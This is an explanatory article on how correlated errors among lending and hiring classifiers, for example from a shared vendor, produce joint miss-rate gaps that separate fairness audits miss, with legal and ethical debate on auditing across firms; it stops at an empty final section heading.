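# Correlated errors between classifiers, shared vendors, and what separate fairness audits miss

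## How the mistakes of several classifiers combine

Lenders, employers, insurers and universities often use classifiers, which are rules usually learned from past data, to decide which applicants to accept. Many classifiers work in two steps, as *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) describes. A model gives each applicant a score, such as a credit score, and the firm accepts everyone above some threshold. A fairness audit compares how a classifier treats different groups, and usually examines one classifier at a time. But applicants often try several firms. If one bank wrongly refuses someone a loan, another bank may grant it, unless that bank makes the same mistake.

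Banks and employers can make the same mistake because they bought the same product. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) reports that as of May 2023, over 60% of the Fortune 100 companies used algorithms from a single vendor, HireVue. Researchers use the term algorithmic monoculture for many firms relying on the same or similar algorithms. The arithmetic of shared mistakes doesn't depend on their cause, and two lenders are enough to illustrate it.

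### Two lenders and one vendor

In an example from *Fairness under Competition* (Gradwohl, Shapira and Tennenholtz, 2025), two lenders serve two groups of borrowers. Each lender has plenty of data on group 1, different from the other lender's, and trains its own classifier on it. Neither has enough data on group 0, so both use the same classifier from an outside vendor. When a borrower applies to both lenders, the two decisions therefore come from different classifiers if the borrower is in group 1, but from the same classifier if the borrower is in group 0.

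A qualified applicant is one who would repay the loan or, in hiring, do the job well. The firm cannot know who is qualified when it decides. A miss, or false negative, occurs when the classifier refuses a qualified applicant, and its miss rate, written β, is the share of qualified applicants it refuses. Suppose every model in the example, including the vendor's, has a miss rate of 10%. Each lender then refuses 100 out of 1,000 qualified applicants from either group.

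Both lenders pass the test that Hardt and colleagues named equal opportunity, which requires that people who pay back their loans "have an equal opportunity of getting the loan in the first place". Qualified applicants must have the same chance of acceptance in every group, which means that miss rates must be equal. The test does not restrict how the classifier treats unqualified applicants. (A stricter test from the same paper, equalized odds, also requires that the classifier wrongly accept the same share of them in each group.) To run either test, an auditor needs each applicant's group, the true outcome and the classifier's decision, but not another lender's decision about the same applicant.

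A separate audit checks one classifier's rates by group. A joint audit follows the same people across all the firms and checks their final outcomes. Its main measure here is the joint miss rate, the share of qualified applicants whom every firm refuses. In group 0, the second lender repeats the first lender's decisions, so it refuses the same 100 people and the joint miss rate is 10%. In group 1, if the two lenders' mistakes are independent, the second lender refuses a tenth of the 100 people whom the first refused, which leaves 10 people without a loan and makes the joint miss rate 1%. Each lender refuses qualified applicants from both groups at the same rate, yet a qualified applicant from group 0 is ten times as likely to be refused by both. The difference between the groups' joint miss rates, here 9 percentage points, is called the joint gap.

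### Why the correlation concerns qualified applicants only

The two groups differ only in ρ, the error correlation between the classifiers. It measures how strongly the classifiers tend to miss the same qualified applicants, and is 0 if their misses are independent and 1 if they are identical.

A correlation computed from all the decisions lenders have on file would be misleading, because two good classifiers agree most of the time by both being right. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026), a paper that compares vision models with people, gives the example of two observers who answer independently and are each right 95% of the time. They are both right in 90.25% of cases and both wrong in 0.25%, so they agree in 90.5% of cases even though their errors are uncorrelated.

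Correlating the decisions instead of counting agreements does not solve the problem. Suppose we add 1,000 unqualified applicants to the 1,000 qualified ones from group 1, and each lender wrongly accepts 10% of the unqualified, again independently. Both lenders accept 810 of the qualified applicants and 10 of the unqualified, or 820 of the 2,000. Each lender accepts 1,000 in total, so unrelated decisions would produce only 500 double acceptances. The correlation between the two sets of decisions is 0.64. All of it comes from the lenders' ability to tell good borrowers from bad ones, though it could easily be mistaken for strong evidence of a common flaw. The correlation is zero among the 1,000 qualified applicants alone.

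The usual solution is to measure correlation only among cases with the same true label. Gradwohl and colleagues compute ρ among qualified borrowers only, and separately within each group. *Algebraic Evaluation Theorems* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2024), a paper on grading classifiers without an answer key, defines the error correlation of two classifiers separately for each true label.

Medical statisticians met the same issue with patients who take more than one diagnostic test. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* (Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) uses one correlation for patients who have the disease and another for patients who do not. In its data on a repeated stool test for bowel cancer, the correlation between the first and second results was 0.667 among patients with cancer and 0.479 among patients without it. In lending, a qualified applicant corresponds to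 a patient with the disease, because each is the person the test is meant to find. The joint miss rate therefore does not depend on how strongly two lenders agree about unqualified applicants.

### The formula for two classifiers

Suppose we pick a qualified applicant at random from one group. Let M₁ equal 1 if the first lender misses this applicant and 0 otherwise, and define M₂ the same way for the second lender. The average of M₁ is the first lender's miss rate, β₁. The standard deviation of M₁ is σ₁ = √(β₁(1−β₁)), as for any quantity that equals 1 with probability β₁ and 0 otherwise.

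The product M₁M₂ equals 1 only when both lenders miss the applicant, so its average is the joint miss rate, J. The covariance of M₁ and M₂ is the average of their product minus the product of their averages, or J − β₁β₂. Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations gives the correlation:

ρ = (J − β₁β₂) / (σ₁σ₂)

Solving for J gives the joint miss rate:

**J = β₁β₂ + ρσ₁σ₂**

Gradwohl and colleagues reach the same formula using acceptances instead of misses, which does not change ρ. The term β₁β₂ is the joint miss rate if mistakes were independent, and ρσ₁σ₂ is the amount the correlation adds, or subtracts if ρ is negative.

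With both miss rates at 0.10, each σ is √(0.10 × 0.90) = 0.3, and the formula becomes J = 0.01 + 0.09ρ. For 1,000 qualified applicants who each apply to both lenders, it gives the following numbers of people:

| Error correlation ρ | Both lenders refuse | Exactly one refuses | Both accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 180 | 810 |
| 0.3 | 37 | 126 | 837 |
| 1 | 100 | 0 | 900 |

The lenders issue 200 wrongful refusals in every row, and the correlation only changes how they are spread across people. At ρ = 0 they fall on 190 different people, nearly all of whom still get a loan from the other lender. At ρ = 1 they fall on 100 people, none of whom gets a loan. The number of people with two offers rises from 810 to 900.

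When two lenders each miss 10% of qualified applicants, a correlation of 0.3 between their mistakes nearly quadruples the number of qualified people with no offer. If both lenders have the same miss rate β, the chance that the second refuses a qualified applicant whom the first refused is β + ρ(1−β). That is 10% if the mistakes are independent and 37% at ρ = 0.3. The multiple is larger for more accurate classifiers, although they leave far fewer qualified people with no offer. With miss rates of 1%, independent lenders would both refuse 1 qualified applicant in 10,000, and lenders with ρ = 0.3 would both refuse about 31.

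ρ can take intermediate values even without a shared vendor, because models from different companies can also err on the same cases. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports substantial agreement between language models even on questions that both get wrong.

The stool test that Fanshawe and colleagues examine has the same structure as the lending example and almost the same numbers. If a doctor refers a patient for further examination when either of two tests is positive, the doctor will overlook a cancer only if both tests miss it, just as a qualified borrower goes without a loan only if both lenders refuse. A single test missed 1 of 10 cancers, and Fanshawe and colleagues used this 10% miss rate to calculate how many cancers two tests would miss. If the tests' mistakes were independent, the pair would miss about 10 of every 1,000 cancers. If the mistakes had correlations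 of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, the pair would miss about 32, 55 and 78.

The second test detected eight of the nine cancers that the first test had found and missed the one that the first had missed. Repeating the test therefore found no additional cancers in this sample. Ten cancers are far too few to estimate a correlation precisely, but the case shows how wrong a calculation from separate miss rates can be if it assumes independence.

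### What the separate miss rates leave open

A separate audit of each lender yields β₁ and β₂. It yields nothing about ρ. The two miss rates do set limits on the joint miss rate, which statisticians know as the Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds:

max(0, β₁ + β₂ − 1) ≤ J ≤ min(β₁, β₂)

The upper limit holds because the number of people both lenders miss cannot exceed the number missed by the lender with fewer misses. The two numbers are equal when the other lender also misses all of those people. The lower limit is zero if the lenders' miss rates add up to 100% or less. If the rates add up to more, the lenders must miss some of the same people. For example, if one lender misses 60% of qualified applicants and the other misses 70%, at least 30% of the applicants must be missed by both, because the rates add up to 130%.

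In the lending example, the limits are 0 and 100 people out of 1,000. The number is 100 if the lenders refuse the same hundred qualified applicants, and 0 if they refuse entirely different ones, which corresponds to a correlation of about −0.11. Every number in between is also compatible with a miss rate of exactly 10% in each audit. Larger samples would make the estimates of β₁ and β₂ more precise but would not narrow the range between the limits.

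The same limits restrict ρ, which can reach 1 only if the two miss rates are equal. If one lender misses 5% of qualified applicants and the other misses 20%, both can refuse at most 50 of every 1,000 qualified applicants, and ρ can be at most about 0.46. A correlation that looks moderate may therefore be the highest possible for those miss rates. In the stool-test data, the first test missed one cancer in ten and the second missed two in ten, so the correlation of 0.667 for cancer patients is the maximum.

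### Shared errors and shared refusals

Two lenders who refuse the same person may both be right, so correlated refusals are not necessarily correlated errors. The errors are correlated if both lenders tend to refuse the same *qualified* people. In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) introduced a measure of how much firms' failures overlap, where a failure may be either a classification error or a refusal. It divides the share of people who fail everywhere by the share one would expect if each firm's failures fell on people independently. A value of 1 means no more overlap than chance would produce. They note that some people are justifiably refused everywhere, such as would-be lawyers who have not passed the bar exam.

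The choice between the two makes a large difference. In the earlier example, group 1 has 2,000 applicants, half of them qualified. If two lenders make independent mistakes, they refuse the same 10 qualified applicants and the same 810 unqualified ones. The ratio is exactly 1 for misses among the qualified, but 1.64 for refusals, because both lenders refuse 820 applicants and chance would predict 500. An auditor who looked only at refusals would find a marked tendency to refuse the same people, even though the lenders' mistakes are independent.

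Comparing total refusals can also hide a real problem. Suppose group 0 has the same make-up, and the vendor's classifier also wrongly accepts 10% of unqualified applicants. Then 1,000 of the 2,000 applicants from group 0 are refused by both lenders, compared with 820 from group 1, a difference of about a fifth. Among qualified applicants, both lenders refuse 100 from group 0 and 10 from group 1, a tenfold difference.

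In general, the share of all applicants whom both lenders refuse is a sum of two parts:

π(β₁β₂ + c) + (1−π)(s₁s₂ + d)

Here π is the share of applicants who are qualified, and s₁ and s₂ are the shares of unqualified applicants whom each lender rightly refuses. The covariances between the lenders' decisions among qualified and unqualified applicants are c and d, respectively, and c is the ρσ₁σ₂ of the earlier formula. *A Bayesian framework for estimating the incremental value of a diagnostic test* makes the same split for patients with two negative test results, some of whom are ill and some healthy. When nobody knows who is ill, it counts seven quantities to estimate but only three independent numbers from the two tests, so the data cannot determine all seven without outside assumptions. The same holds for two lenders whose records show who got a loan but not who would have repaid it.

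When reasonably accurate classifiers agree, they are usually right. Corrada-Emmanuel trained classifiers on separate sets of US census records, using different personal characteristics for each, to predict whether someone had a job. Their errors were nearly independent. In one test on 20,000 people, three of the classifiers all labelled the same 8,208 people as employed. The label was right for 8,073 of them and wrong for the other 135. Corrada-Emmanuel could separate the correct labels from the errors only because the census records contain the true answer, which hiring records seldom do. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* finds that more people were rejected by every employer than chance would predict, but it has no independent measure of how well those people would have done the jobs.

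Separate audits leave the joint miss rate largely undetermined, and researchers and regulators disagree about what to do about it. The case for auditing each model separately is that a firm controls only its own decisions, and US guidance on employment discrimination accordingly examines one job at a time. Gradwohl and colleagues would look at outcomes across firms, because a qualified borrower needs an offer from only one lender. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, doubt that shared errors are necessarily harmful, because if the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of candidates end up without one whether firms share an algorithm or use different ones.

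## The case for auditing each model separately

Suppose one lender uses an outside vendor's classifier for borrowers in group 0, and a second lender uses a different one. Each classifier misses 10% of qualified borrowers, and their mistakes are independent, so 1% of qualified borrowers are wrongly rejected by both. Then the second lender switches to the first lender's classifier, and the joint miss rate in group 0 rises to 10%. The first lender has changed nothing and still refuses the same people. If the law made lenders answer for the joint gap, the first lender could be in breach because of another company's purchase, which it may not know about.

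The main argument for separate audits is that a firm should answer for what it controls. It chooses its own model and threshold, but not its competitors'. US employment law applies a similar principle. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits employers from discriminating by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court extended it to disparate impact, so an employer can be liable for a neutral-looking practice that excludes more of one group, even if it didn't intend to discriminate. But plaintiffs must show what caused the difference. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a Justice Department opinion critical of how regulators have used the doctrine, traces this requirement to a 1989 case about an Alaskan salmon cannery. Most of the cannery workers were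 non-white and most of the other employees were white. The Court held that this imbalance was not enough, because it could have "innocent causes", and that the plaintiffs had to identify the specific practice responsible. Congress overrode another part of the ruling in 1991 but kept this requirement.

Separate audits are also easier to carry out and enforce. A lender has records of its own applicants and decisions, whereas a joint audit needs records that link the same people across competing firms. A regulator can order a firm to fix a biased model, but it is less clear which firm should have to close a joint gap. In the example, either lender could close the gap by leaving the vendor, so neither is more at fault. If both switched to the same new vendor, the gap would open again.

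A biased model also does harm whatever other firms do. Suppose one lender wrongly rejects 20% of qualified borrowers in group 0 and 10% in group 1, while a second lender wrongly rejects 10% in both groups, and the lenders' errors are independent. Qualified borrowers who apply only to the first lender are twice as likely to go without a loan if they are in group 0. Among those who apply to both, 2% of group 0 are rejected by both lenders, compared with 1% of group 1. Of 1,000 qualified borrowers in group 0 who apply to both, the first lender rejects 200. The second accepts 180 of those 200, but they have no other offer to compare. In total, 720 of the 1,000 receive two offers, compared with 810 of every 1,000 in group 1.

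### The four-fifths rule

The best-known rule for auditing one employer at a time comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, adopted them in 1978 with three other federal agencies. Under the Guidelines, a selection procedure that has an adverse impact on a group counts as discrimination unless the employer has validated it, for example with data showing that its results predict job performance.

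To check for adverse impact, the employer calculates each group's selection rate, which is the share of its applicants who are selected, and divides it by the highest group's rate to get the impact ratio. The Code of Federal Regulations (2010) sets the threshold at four-fifths, so a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign.

A low ratio can arise by chance if there are few applicants, so auditors usually add a significance test. Bommasani and colleagues count a difference as adverse impact only if the ratio is below 0.8 and the following quantity is at least 1.96:

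z = (a₁ − a₀) / √(p(1−p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₀))

Here a₁ and a₀ are the two groups' selection rates, with group 1 the most selected, n₁ and n₀ are their numbers of applicants, and p is the selection rate for both groups together. The denominator is the typical size of the difference that chance alone would produce. If an employer really treated both groups alike, z would be more than 1.96 away from zero only about one time in twenty. Three invented employers show how the two conditions interact:

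| Employer | Selected from group 1 | Selected from group 0 | Impact ratio | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 40 of 80 (50%) | 7 of 20 (35%) | 0.70 | 1.20 |
| Medium | 200 of 400 (50%) | 35 of 100 (35%) | 0.70 | 2.69 |
| Large | 5,000 of 10,000 (50%) | 4,500 of 10,000 (45%) | 0.90 | 7.08 |

Only the medium employer meets both conditions. The small one has the same selection rates but too few applicants to rule out chance. At the large one, chance is not a plausible explanation, but the difference is too small to breach the four-fifths threshold.

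The employer makes this calculation for each job, normally for the whole selection process. If the process has an adverse impact, the employer must find out which step causes it. If it doesn't, the agencies ask about individual steps only in limited circumstances. Suppose a screening algorithm passes 60% of group 1 and 42% of group 0, a ratio of 0.70, and interviewers then choose 50% of the remaining group 1 candidates and 65% of the remaining group 0 candidates. The overall rates are 30% and 27.3%, a ratio of 0.91. The Guidelines therefore combine several decisions about the same people, as a joint audit would, but only decisions by one employer about one job.

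Even if a plaintiff shows that a particular practice causes an adverse impact, the employer can defend the practice as job-related and consistent with business necessity. The plaintiff can still win by showing that the employer refused an equally effective alternative with less impact. An employer that shares a vendor with others could switch to a classifier that is just as accurate but makes its mistakes on different people, which could reduce the joint miss rate in group 0 from 10% to 1%. But if the new classifier selected each group at the same rates as the old one, the employer's own impact ratio would not change, so the switch would not count as an alternative with less impact.

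### New York City's pooled audits

If other employers use the same tool, pooling their data is a simple remedy for the small employer's problem. Five employers with the small employer's figures would together have selected 200 of 400 applicants from group 1 and 35 of 100 from group 0, the same figures as the medium employer. An auditor with all their data could distinguish the pattern from chance, which none of the five could do alone.

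New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021 lets employers pool data for bias audits of hiring tools. According to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), the law bars employers and employment agencies from using an automated hiring tool in the city unless it has had a bias audit and they give the required notices. The final rules, summarised in the department's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), require impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. The audit must be no more than a year old. Employers that use the same tool may rely on the same audit if they give the independent auditor any historical data they have. According to the law firm Seyfarth Shaw, an employer that has never used the tool can rely entirely on other employers' data. If there is too little historical data, the auditor may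 use test data, but the published summary must explain why and describe where the test data came from.

The rules, which American Legal Publishing reproduces online, include a worked example. A vendor gives an auditor selection records collected from several employers. The employers selected 412 of 797 white applicants and 170 of 390 Black applicants. The impact ratio is 0.84, above the four-fifths threshold, but the formula above gives a z of about 2.6, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Local Law 144 requires an audit but does not set a minimum ratio. Other laws determine how large a difference is unlawful.

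The audit pools the vendor's data from several firms but does not track people across firms. Suppose 1,000 people from each of two groups apply to the same two employers, and each employer selects 500 from each group. The pooled table shows 1,000 selections from 2,000 applications for each group, an impact ratio of 1.00. If the employers' decisions are independent in group 1 and identical in group 0, both employers refuse 250 people from group 1 and 500 from group 0. At least one employer therefore selects 75% of group 1 but only 50% of group 0. The ratio of those rates is 0.67, which fails the four-fifths test, but no one is required to calculate it.

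Pooling data can also hide differences between employers, as Bommasani and colleagues found when they examined one vendor's positions separately. Pooling helps most when employers are small and use a tool in the same way. Local Law 144 allows auditors to combine data from several firms to get a larger sample, but it does not require anyone to check whether the same applicants failed at more than one of them.

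### US enforcement since 2025

The federal government now largely opposes the rules that made the four-fifths test important. In April 2025, President Trump's Executive Order 14281 directed agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement a low priority. For the EEOC, this included dismissing existing litigation, according to Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026).

On 9 June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel went further and concluded that the Guidelines are unconstitutional. Its main objection was that they push employers to make decisions based on race. It cited New Haven's fire department, which threw out promotion exam results because white firefighters had done better and the city feared a disparate-impact claim. The Office reads disparate-impact liability as a way to uncover intentional discrimination. On that reading, employers need only show that a practice rationally serves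 a valid business purpose, and plaintiffs must prove that the practice itself caused the disparity.

The same objection would apply with more force to a joint audit that required corrections. A firm required to change a fair model to offset racial differences in other firms' refusals would be acting because of race, to fix a problem it had not caused. An older EEOC rule on affirmative action asked employers to consider the effects of discrimination by "other persons or institutions". The Office of Legal Counsel criticised the rule for ignoring causation, and the EEOC withdrew it on 6 July 2026.

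Other agencies have acted on the opinion or removed related rules. The federal personnel office, OPM, deleted references to the Guidelines from its hiring regulations in July. Crowell & Moring's *OFCCP Completes Overhaul of Federal Contractor Compliance Framework* reports that the Labor Department rescinded its copy of the Guidelines for federal contractors, effective 26 October. The EEOC's copy was due to be withdrawn next. The law firm Ogletree Deakins describes a regulatory agenda that projected a final decision in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027, and Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal has gone to the White House for review.

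Withdrawing the Guidelines would not repeal Title VII, which provides for disparate-impact claims that private plaintiffs and state agencies can still bring. Ogletree Deakins points out that employers would lose the standard method of defending a selection procedure but would still need a defence. Auditors could also lose the records they would use. The White House approved the Guidelines' record-keeping requirements for another three years in June 2026, according to DirectEmployers (2026), an employers' association, but the EEOC's agenda includes a separate proposal to abolish them. If employers stop recording applicants' race and sex, nobody will be able to calculate impact ratios, within one firm or across several.

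### The EU AI Act

The European Union regulates the AI system itself. Its AI Act classifies systems that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. The provider, usually the vendor, must examine its training data for biases that could lead to discrimination, design the system so that people can oversee it, and monitor its performance after sale. The employer or lender that uses the system must assign someone to oversee it and follow the provider's instructions. Before first using a credit-scoring system, a lender must also assess how it could affect people's fundamental rights.

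None of these duties applies yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, postponed them to 2 December 2027 (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). The amendments, in force since 27 July 2026, also give companies a broader legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias. Auditors need such data because they cannot compare ethnic groups without knowing who belongs to which.

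A provider that monitors its system may collect data from many employers or lenders, so it could notice that the system repeatedly rejects the same people, but the Act does not require it to count them. Two lenders that train their own systems have even less reason to compare results, because each is responsible only for its own system.

### Vendor liability and *Mobley v. Workday*

If companies should be responsible for what they control, a vendor whose model rejects applicants at hundreds of employers is an obvious one to hold responsible. An American court is considering whether the law allows vendors to be held responsible in this way. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through the hiring software company Workday and that its screening tools discriminated against him because of his race, age and disability.

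Title VII and the related statutes apply to employers, and Workday was not hiring Mobley. In 2024 the federal court for Northern California rejected his argument that Workday was an employment agency, because nothing showed that it recruited candidates. Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026) reports that the court did accept that Workday could be an agent of its customers, because they had plausibly delegated to it the job of rejecting and advancing candidates. The statutes' definition of an employer includes agents.

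On 16 May 2025 the court preliminarily approved a collective action over age discrimination. Fisher Phillips' *Discrimination Lawsuit Over Workday's AI Hiring Tools Can Proceed as Class Action* explains that Mobley could notify other people aged 40 or over who had applied through Workday's system and allegedly been denied a recommendation. Workday argued in January 2026 that the age discrimination statute does not protect job applicants from disparate impact, and HR Dive notes that two federal appeals courts have taken that view. The Office of Legal Counsel's opinion does not cover age claims. The plaintiffs filed a third amended complaint in March 2026 (Chang, 2026, *Algorithm as Agent*). In June the court also allowed disability claims alleging that the software may penalise signs of illness such as gaps in employment, according to the law firm Freeman Mathis & Gary. These rulings decide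 which claims may proceed, and none finds that Workday discriminated.

Of these legal developments, *Mobley* comes closest to a review across firms, because one case covers people who applied to many employers. But an age claim of this kind depends on whether the software disadvantages older applicants as a group. The plaintiffs do not have to show that the same older applicants were rejected everywhere, and showing this would not be enough if older and younger applicants had the same rejection rates. Vendor liability therefore applies to the vendor of a biased model that many firms share, but it would not apply to the vendor in the two-lender example, whose classifier misses 10% of qualified borrowers, the same rate as the lenders' own classifiers. It also would not help if the shared mistakes came from models that different companies had trained separately.

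### What a passed audit guarantees

The four-fifths test measures whether an employer selects people from each group at similar rates, not whether it misses qualified people at similar rates. Suppose each group has 1,000 applicants, of whom 500 are qualified, and the employer selects 500 from each. It selects 450 qualified and 50 unqualified applicants from group 1, but 300 qualified and 200 unqualified applicants from group 0. The impact ratio is 1.00, although the miss rate is 10% in group 1 and 40% in group 0. A classifier can also fail the test without making any errors. If 600 applicants in group 1 and 400 in group 0 are qualified and the employer selects exactly those people, the impact ratio is 0.67.

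The equal opportunity test avoids both problems because it compares miss rates directly, although a firm seldom learns how the people it refused would have done. Passing it also limits the joint gap, because the joint miss rate can never exceed either lender's own. If two lenders each miss 10% of qualified applicants in both groups, the joint gap cannot exceed 10 percentage points, and if they each miss 1%, it cannot exceed 1 point. A regulator without data linking the two lenders could therefore still limit the joint gap by requiring miss rates to be low as well as equal.

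This works only if firms can accept nearly everyone who is qualified. Many lenders can, but an employer has a limited number of jobs. Suppose two employers receive applications from the same people, and each has room for half of the qualified applicants in each group. Even with perfect information, each must reject the other half. If they choose different people from group 1 but the same people from group 0, every qualified applicant in group 1 gets an offer, while half of those in group 0 get none. Both employers still pass their separate audits, because each rejects 50% of the qualified applicants in each group.

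## The case for auditing outcomes across firms

The case for joint audits starts from the idea that a borrower turned down by every bank may have a complaint that a borrower turned down by only one does not. After a single rejection, a borrower can try another bank, but someone rejected everywhere goes without a loan, even if each bank made the same small and understandable mistake.

Creel and Hellman (2022), in *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, begin by conceding that an isolated arbitrary decision does not wrong anyone. They call a decision arbitrary when the tool behind it serves the employer's own aims less well than it could. Suppose a hiring model has learned to reject graduates of Williams College because the few in its training data happened to be bad employees, and it now rejects a graduate who would do the job well. To object, she would have to say that the employer owes it to her to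 pursue its own interests efficiently, and Creel and Hellman see no basis for such a duty. She would have a complaint if the employer had rejected her because of her race, or had announced criteria that she relied on and then ignored them, but the wrong would then be discrimination or a broken promise rather than arbitrariness.

If most employers use the same model, an applicant it wrongly rejects cannot easily get around the mistake by applying elsewhere. Creel and Hellman argue that exclusion from a large part of the job or loan market is a moral problem in its own right. They do not tie this to one moral theory, because several would support it. Someone who is shut out may be unable to develop her abilities, may have too few options to live autonomously, or may end up among the worst-off. The exclusion is more serious when more firms use the tool and when the opportunity they deny matters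 more. Serious exclusion needs a justification, which an arbitrary tool lacks. An accurate tool at least serves the firm's interests, but Creel and Hellman doubt that this is enough when the exclusion is nearly complete.

Creel and Hellman's argument is about individuals, and would apply even if everyone belonged to the same group. They point out that a model can have equal miss rates in every group and still misjudge the same people repeatedly. One reply is that if an auditor may define groups after seeing the results, every imperfect classifier is "unfair" to the group of people it gets wrong. Creel and Hellman agree that a single mistake is not unfair to the person it affects, but they object when the same people are misjudged everywhere.

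Auditors have two reasons to look across firms. The first is the joint miss rate itself. Creel and Hellman's argument is about this rate, whichever group people belong to. The second is the gap between groups in that rate. Creel and Hellman note that a pattern that looks merely irrational at one employer may amount to disparate impact across many.

### Who would have to act

An advantage of separate audits is that each firm controls what its audit measures. But a regulator can measure a joint gap without making each lender liable for it. Creel and Hellman suggest that the state could stop one company's algorithms from dominating a sector, which would not require finding any particular firm that uses them at fault. Gradwohl and colleagues recommend "ecosystem-aware audits" and propose regulating the correlation between classifiers, which is a property of the market.

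Firms may also be able to reduce shared mistakes with little loss of accuracy. In an example from Creel and Hellman, ten of 1,000 applicants are well qualified. One model identifies all of them except Juan, and another identifies all except Alice. The models are equally accurate, so an employer has no reason to prefer either. If two employers both use the first model, both reject Juan. If each employer instead chooses a model at random, the chance that both reject Juan is one in four, and the same is true for Alice. Creel and Hellman also cite evidence that real scoring systems disagree, a finding that 29% of consumers had credit scores at least 50 points apart at different US credit bureaus.

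The employers still make two mistakes in total, however they choose their models. Hedden and Raghavan question whether spreading mistakes does any good when the number of jobs is fixed. Creel and Hellman answer that if errors will remain, it is better to spread them across people than to concentrate them on the same person.

### Colleges that are each fair

Before the work on lenders, Dwork and Ilvento (2018) had studied this problem mathematically. In *Fairness Under Composition*, they asked whether a system made of fair classifiers is itself fair. One of their main examples is college admissions, where a student needs an offer from the first college or the second or the third. They call the system "OR-fair" if students are treated fairly in their chances of getting at least one offer.

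Under Dwork and Ilvento's main definition of fairness, which applies to individuals, two people's chances of acceptance may differ by no more than their qualifications do. Suppose two students have qualifications of 0.2 and 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. A college that admits them with probabilities of 20% and 10% is fair by this definition. If both students apply to two such colleges, which decide independently, their chances of at least one offer are 36% and 19%. The difference is 17 percentage points, more than the 10 points allowed. It rises to about 27 points with six colleges, then shrinks to only 4 points with thirty. Dwork and Ilvento expect students to apply to perhaps five or ten, too few for the later narrowing to help much. They prove that some set of individually fair classifiers will fail in this way whenever applicants' qualifications differ by degrees.

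Another of their examples concerns groups and is closer to the lending case. All the applicants are qualified enough to count as equals in a group audit, but some are stronger than others. Everyone in group B is of medium strength, and a college admits each of them with a probability of 75%. Half of group A are strong and always get in, while the other half are weaker and get in half the time. The college therefore admits 75% of both groups and passes its audit. Now suppose everyone applies to two colleges of this kind:

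| | Admitted by one given college | Admitted by at least one of two | Rejected by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 75% | 87.5% | 12.5% |
| Group B | 75% | 93.75% | 6.25% |

The colleges share no vendor, and each decides independently on every applicant. The rejections in group A still overlap because they all fall on the weaker half. With a miss rate of 25%, the formula for two classifiers gives an error correlation of (0.125 − 0.0625) / 0.1875, or one third, in group A and zero in group B. More generally, if two firms decide independently and each applicant's chance of being missed is the same at both, the joint miss rate is the square of the average miss rate plus the variance of that chance across applicants. A group in which some qualified people are much harder to recognise than others will therefore have a higher joint miss rate than a more uniform group with the same average miss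 rate.

Dwork and Ilvento do not regard this gap as clearly unfair. A second college brings all these applicants closer together. The difference between the strong and weak halves of group A, for example, falls from 50 percentage points to 25. A college could remove the gap between the groups by treating strong and weak applicants alike, but it would discard useful information to satisfy what Dwork and Ilvento call a technicality. A joint gap is therefore a reason to investigate, but does not by itself prove that anyone was treated unfairly.

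The auditor also has to choose the right final outcome. A college offer is of little use to a student who cannot afford to go, so Dwork and Ilvento would ask whether at least one college gave the student both an offer and enough financial aid. They conclude in *Fairness Under Composition* that testing the parts of a system separately cannot establish whether the whole is fair.

### The joint gap between two lenders

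Gradwohl and colleagues give an exact formula for lenders. In their basic model, a qualified borrower needs one loan and gains nothing from a second offer. Let ρ₀ and ρ₁ be the error correlations in groups 0 and 1. If both lenders' classifiers satisfy equal opportunity, then:

**joint gap = σ₁σ₂|ρ₀ − ρ₁|**

The subscripts of σ refer to the two lenders, and those of ρ to the two groups. The proof needs only the earlier formula for the joint miss rate. Write J₀ and J₁ for the joint miss rates in the two groups:

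J₀ = β₁β₂ + ρ₀σ₁σ₂

J₁ = β₁β₂ + ρ₁σ₁σ₂

Because the first lender passes its audit, its miss rate β₁ is the same in both groups, and so is its standard deviation σ₁ = √(β₁(1−β₁)), which depends only on β₁. The same is true of the second lender's β₂ and σ₂. Subtracting one line from the other cancels β₁β₂ and leaves σ₁σ₂(ρ₀ − ρ₁), whose absolute value is the joint gap.

Separate audits check miss rates, which determine only the scale of the gap. The gap is zero only if the correlation is the same in both groups or one of the classifiers accepts or refuses every qualified applicant. Even moderate correlations can produce a gap. If both lenders miss 10% of qualified applicants in each group and the correlations are 0.5 in group 0 and 0.2 in group 1, the joint miss rates are 5.5% and 2.8%, a gap of 2.7 percentage points.

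In the shared-vendor example, ρ₀ = 1 and ρ₁ = 0. Both lenders have the same miss rate β, and the formula becomes:

joint gap = β(1−β)

At β = 0.10 the gap is 0.09, the same 9 percentage points found earlier by counting people. At β = 0.01 it is 0.99 percentage points. Better classifiers therefore shrink the gap but increase the ratio between the groups' joint miss rates, in this case from 10 to 100.

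A regulator could also close the gap without helping anyone. If both lenders used the vendor's classifier for group 1 as well, the correlation would be 1 in both groups and the joint gap would be zero. But the joint miss rate in group 1 would rise from 1% to 10%, and group 0 would be no better off. On Creel and Hellman's argument, this is clearly worse because more people are shut out. An audit that reported only the gap would show an improvement, so a useful joint audit must also report each group's joint miss rate.

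### Offers and loans

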